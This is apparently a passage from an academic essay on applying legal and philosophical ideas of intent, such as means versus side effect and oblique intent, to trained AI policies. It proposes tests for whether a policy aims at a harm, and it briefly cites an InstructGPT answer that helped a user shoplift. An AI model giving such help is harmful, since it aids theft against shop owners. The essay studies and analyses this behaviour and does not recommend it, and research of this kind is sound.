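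This approach has the awkward consequence that a crude policy that can't tell a hit from a death would intend the death, while a more sophisticated policy that understood the difference could do the same thing and intend only the hit. Anyone who wants judgments of intention to reflect how dangerous or blameworthy a system is should hesitate to excuse the more capable one. FitzPatrick's criterion partly avoids this problem because it treats a means and the harm it constitutes as inseparable for any agent that knows how they are related, however finely the agent could describe them.

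### Harms that an agent foresees

The law often makes it unnecessary to decide whether a harm was a means or a side effect. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a plane owner who puts a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The owner gains nothing from the passengers' deaths, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't intend them. English law can still treat this as murder, because a jury may find that the owner intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and the owner knew it. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, has a separate category for people who act "knowingly", meaning they are aware that a result is practically certain.

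Ashton calls this oblique intent and gives it a formal definition. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if, for some high threshold $C$,

$$P(\text{side effect}\mid\text{action})>C\quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{side effect}\mid\text{action and intended result})>C.$$

The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. A bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off is unlikely to kill anyone, but using one doesn't free the owner from responsibility, because if the owner collects the insurance, the bomb must have gone off and killed everyone on board.

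Neither condition depends on what the agent wants, except that it must have intended some other result. This would settle some disputes over rival goals. In the barrier example, the barrier-seeker breaks the barrier as a side effect, but it obliquely intends to break the barrier if it knows that charging will do so. But the conditions use the agent's own probabilities, so the dispute becomes about what the policy foresaw rather than what it wanted.

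It isn't clear that the policies in these experiments foresaw much. Anyone who knew how the misleading partner worked would have been certain that following it would lead to penalties, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent used its past rewards to predict more penalties. Researchers could test this by changing only the rewards shown to the agent and checking whether the critic's forecast or the agent's moves changed. If neither did, it would be hard to say that the agent foresaw the penalties.

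The shoplifting answer probably fails Ashton's test even if InstructGPT understood the question perfectly, because the user was nearly certain to learn something about stealing but not nearly certain to steal. A model can therefore act recklessly without intending the harm, directly or obliquely.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, note that American tort law also counts a harm as intended if someone knew with substantial certainty that it would happen. They treat legal intent as a way to allocate responsibility, and would hold the people and companies behind an AI system responsible for what it does. Under their approach, a court doesn't have to discover what the network intended. This suits courts, which have to decide who pays, but it does little to help a developer predict what the network will do next.

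### What a policy does when the harm fails

The difference between a means and a side effect matters most for prediction. Foot illustrates it with a tram driver and a judge. The driver steers a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. If that person survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver doesn't get out and kill him. The judge plans to hang an innocent man to satisfy rioters who would otherwise kill five hostages. If the hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill him.

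| Change in the situation | Harm is the end | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm fails to happen | Tries again | Tries again or finds another means | Carries on |
| The harm happens without the policy's help | Stops | Skips that step | Carries on |
| A cheaper, harmless route to its other goals appears | Still causes the harm | Takes the new route | Takes the new route |

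The table applies to a competent policy that understands the change. Its last row shows why a single test isn't enough. A policy that drops a harm when an easier route appears did not want the harm for its own sake, but it may have used the harm as a means. To find out, an experimenter has to prevent the harm, leave the old route otherwise open, and see whether the policy tries to cause the harm some other way.

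In another of Foot's examples, whether the harm is aimed at matters even though blame doesn't depend on it. Some merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous, and some gravediggers hand out the same oil to get more work. Foot says both groups count as murderers in morality and in law. But if someone offered them safe oil at a lower price, the merchants would have every reason to take it, while the gravediggers would have no use for it.

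Whether a harm is a means or a side effect also affects how a developer can prevent it. If it is a side effect, offering the policy a harmless route that works slightly better may be enough. If it is a means, blocking one way of causing it may only lead the policy to look for another, so the developer has to make the harm unnecessary or block every way of causing it. Side effects can still be just as damaging, since an agent that only wanted to chop fast would empty the grid of trees as thoroughly as one that wanted to destroy them.

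Trained policies don't always behave as neatly as the judge and the driver. A policy may keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, as the agent in Keys and Chests did when it collected more keys than it could use. A policy with a fixed response may also repeat a harmful move after the move fails, which looks like persistence, so trying a different method is better evidence of an aim than trying the same one again.

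Gervais and Nay tested for this kind of adaptation. They told an AI agent to build a small web server and introduced problems such as missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. Courts treat similar behaviour in people as evidence of purpose. With so few trials, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about 6%, but the agent was clearly pursuing its task.

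The obstacles in that experiment blocked the task itself, so they couldn't show whether the agent would have taken extra steps to cause a harm. None of the three experiments in this section included a trial that prevented only the harm, though one would be easy to run with a language model. The user could tell the model that a guard had stopped them at the door, that they had gone home without stealing anything, and that they were content not to try again. A model that had only meant to answer the question would have no reason to suggest another way into the shop.
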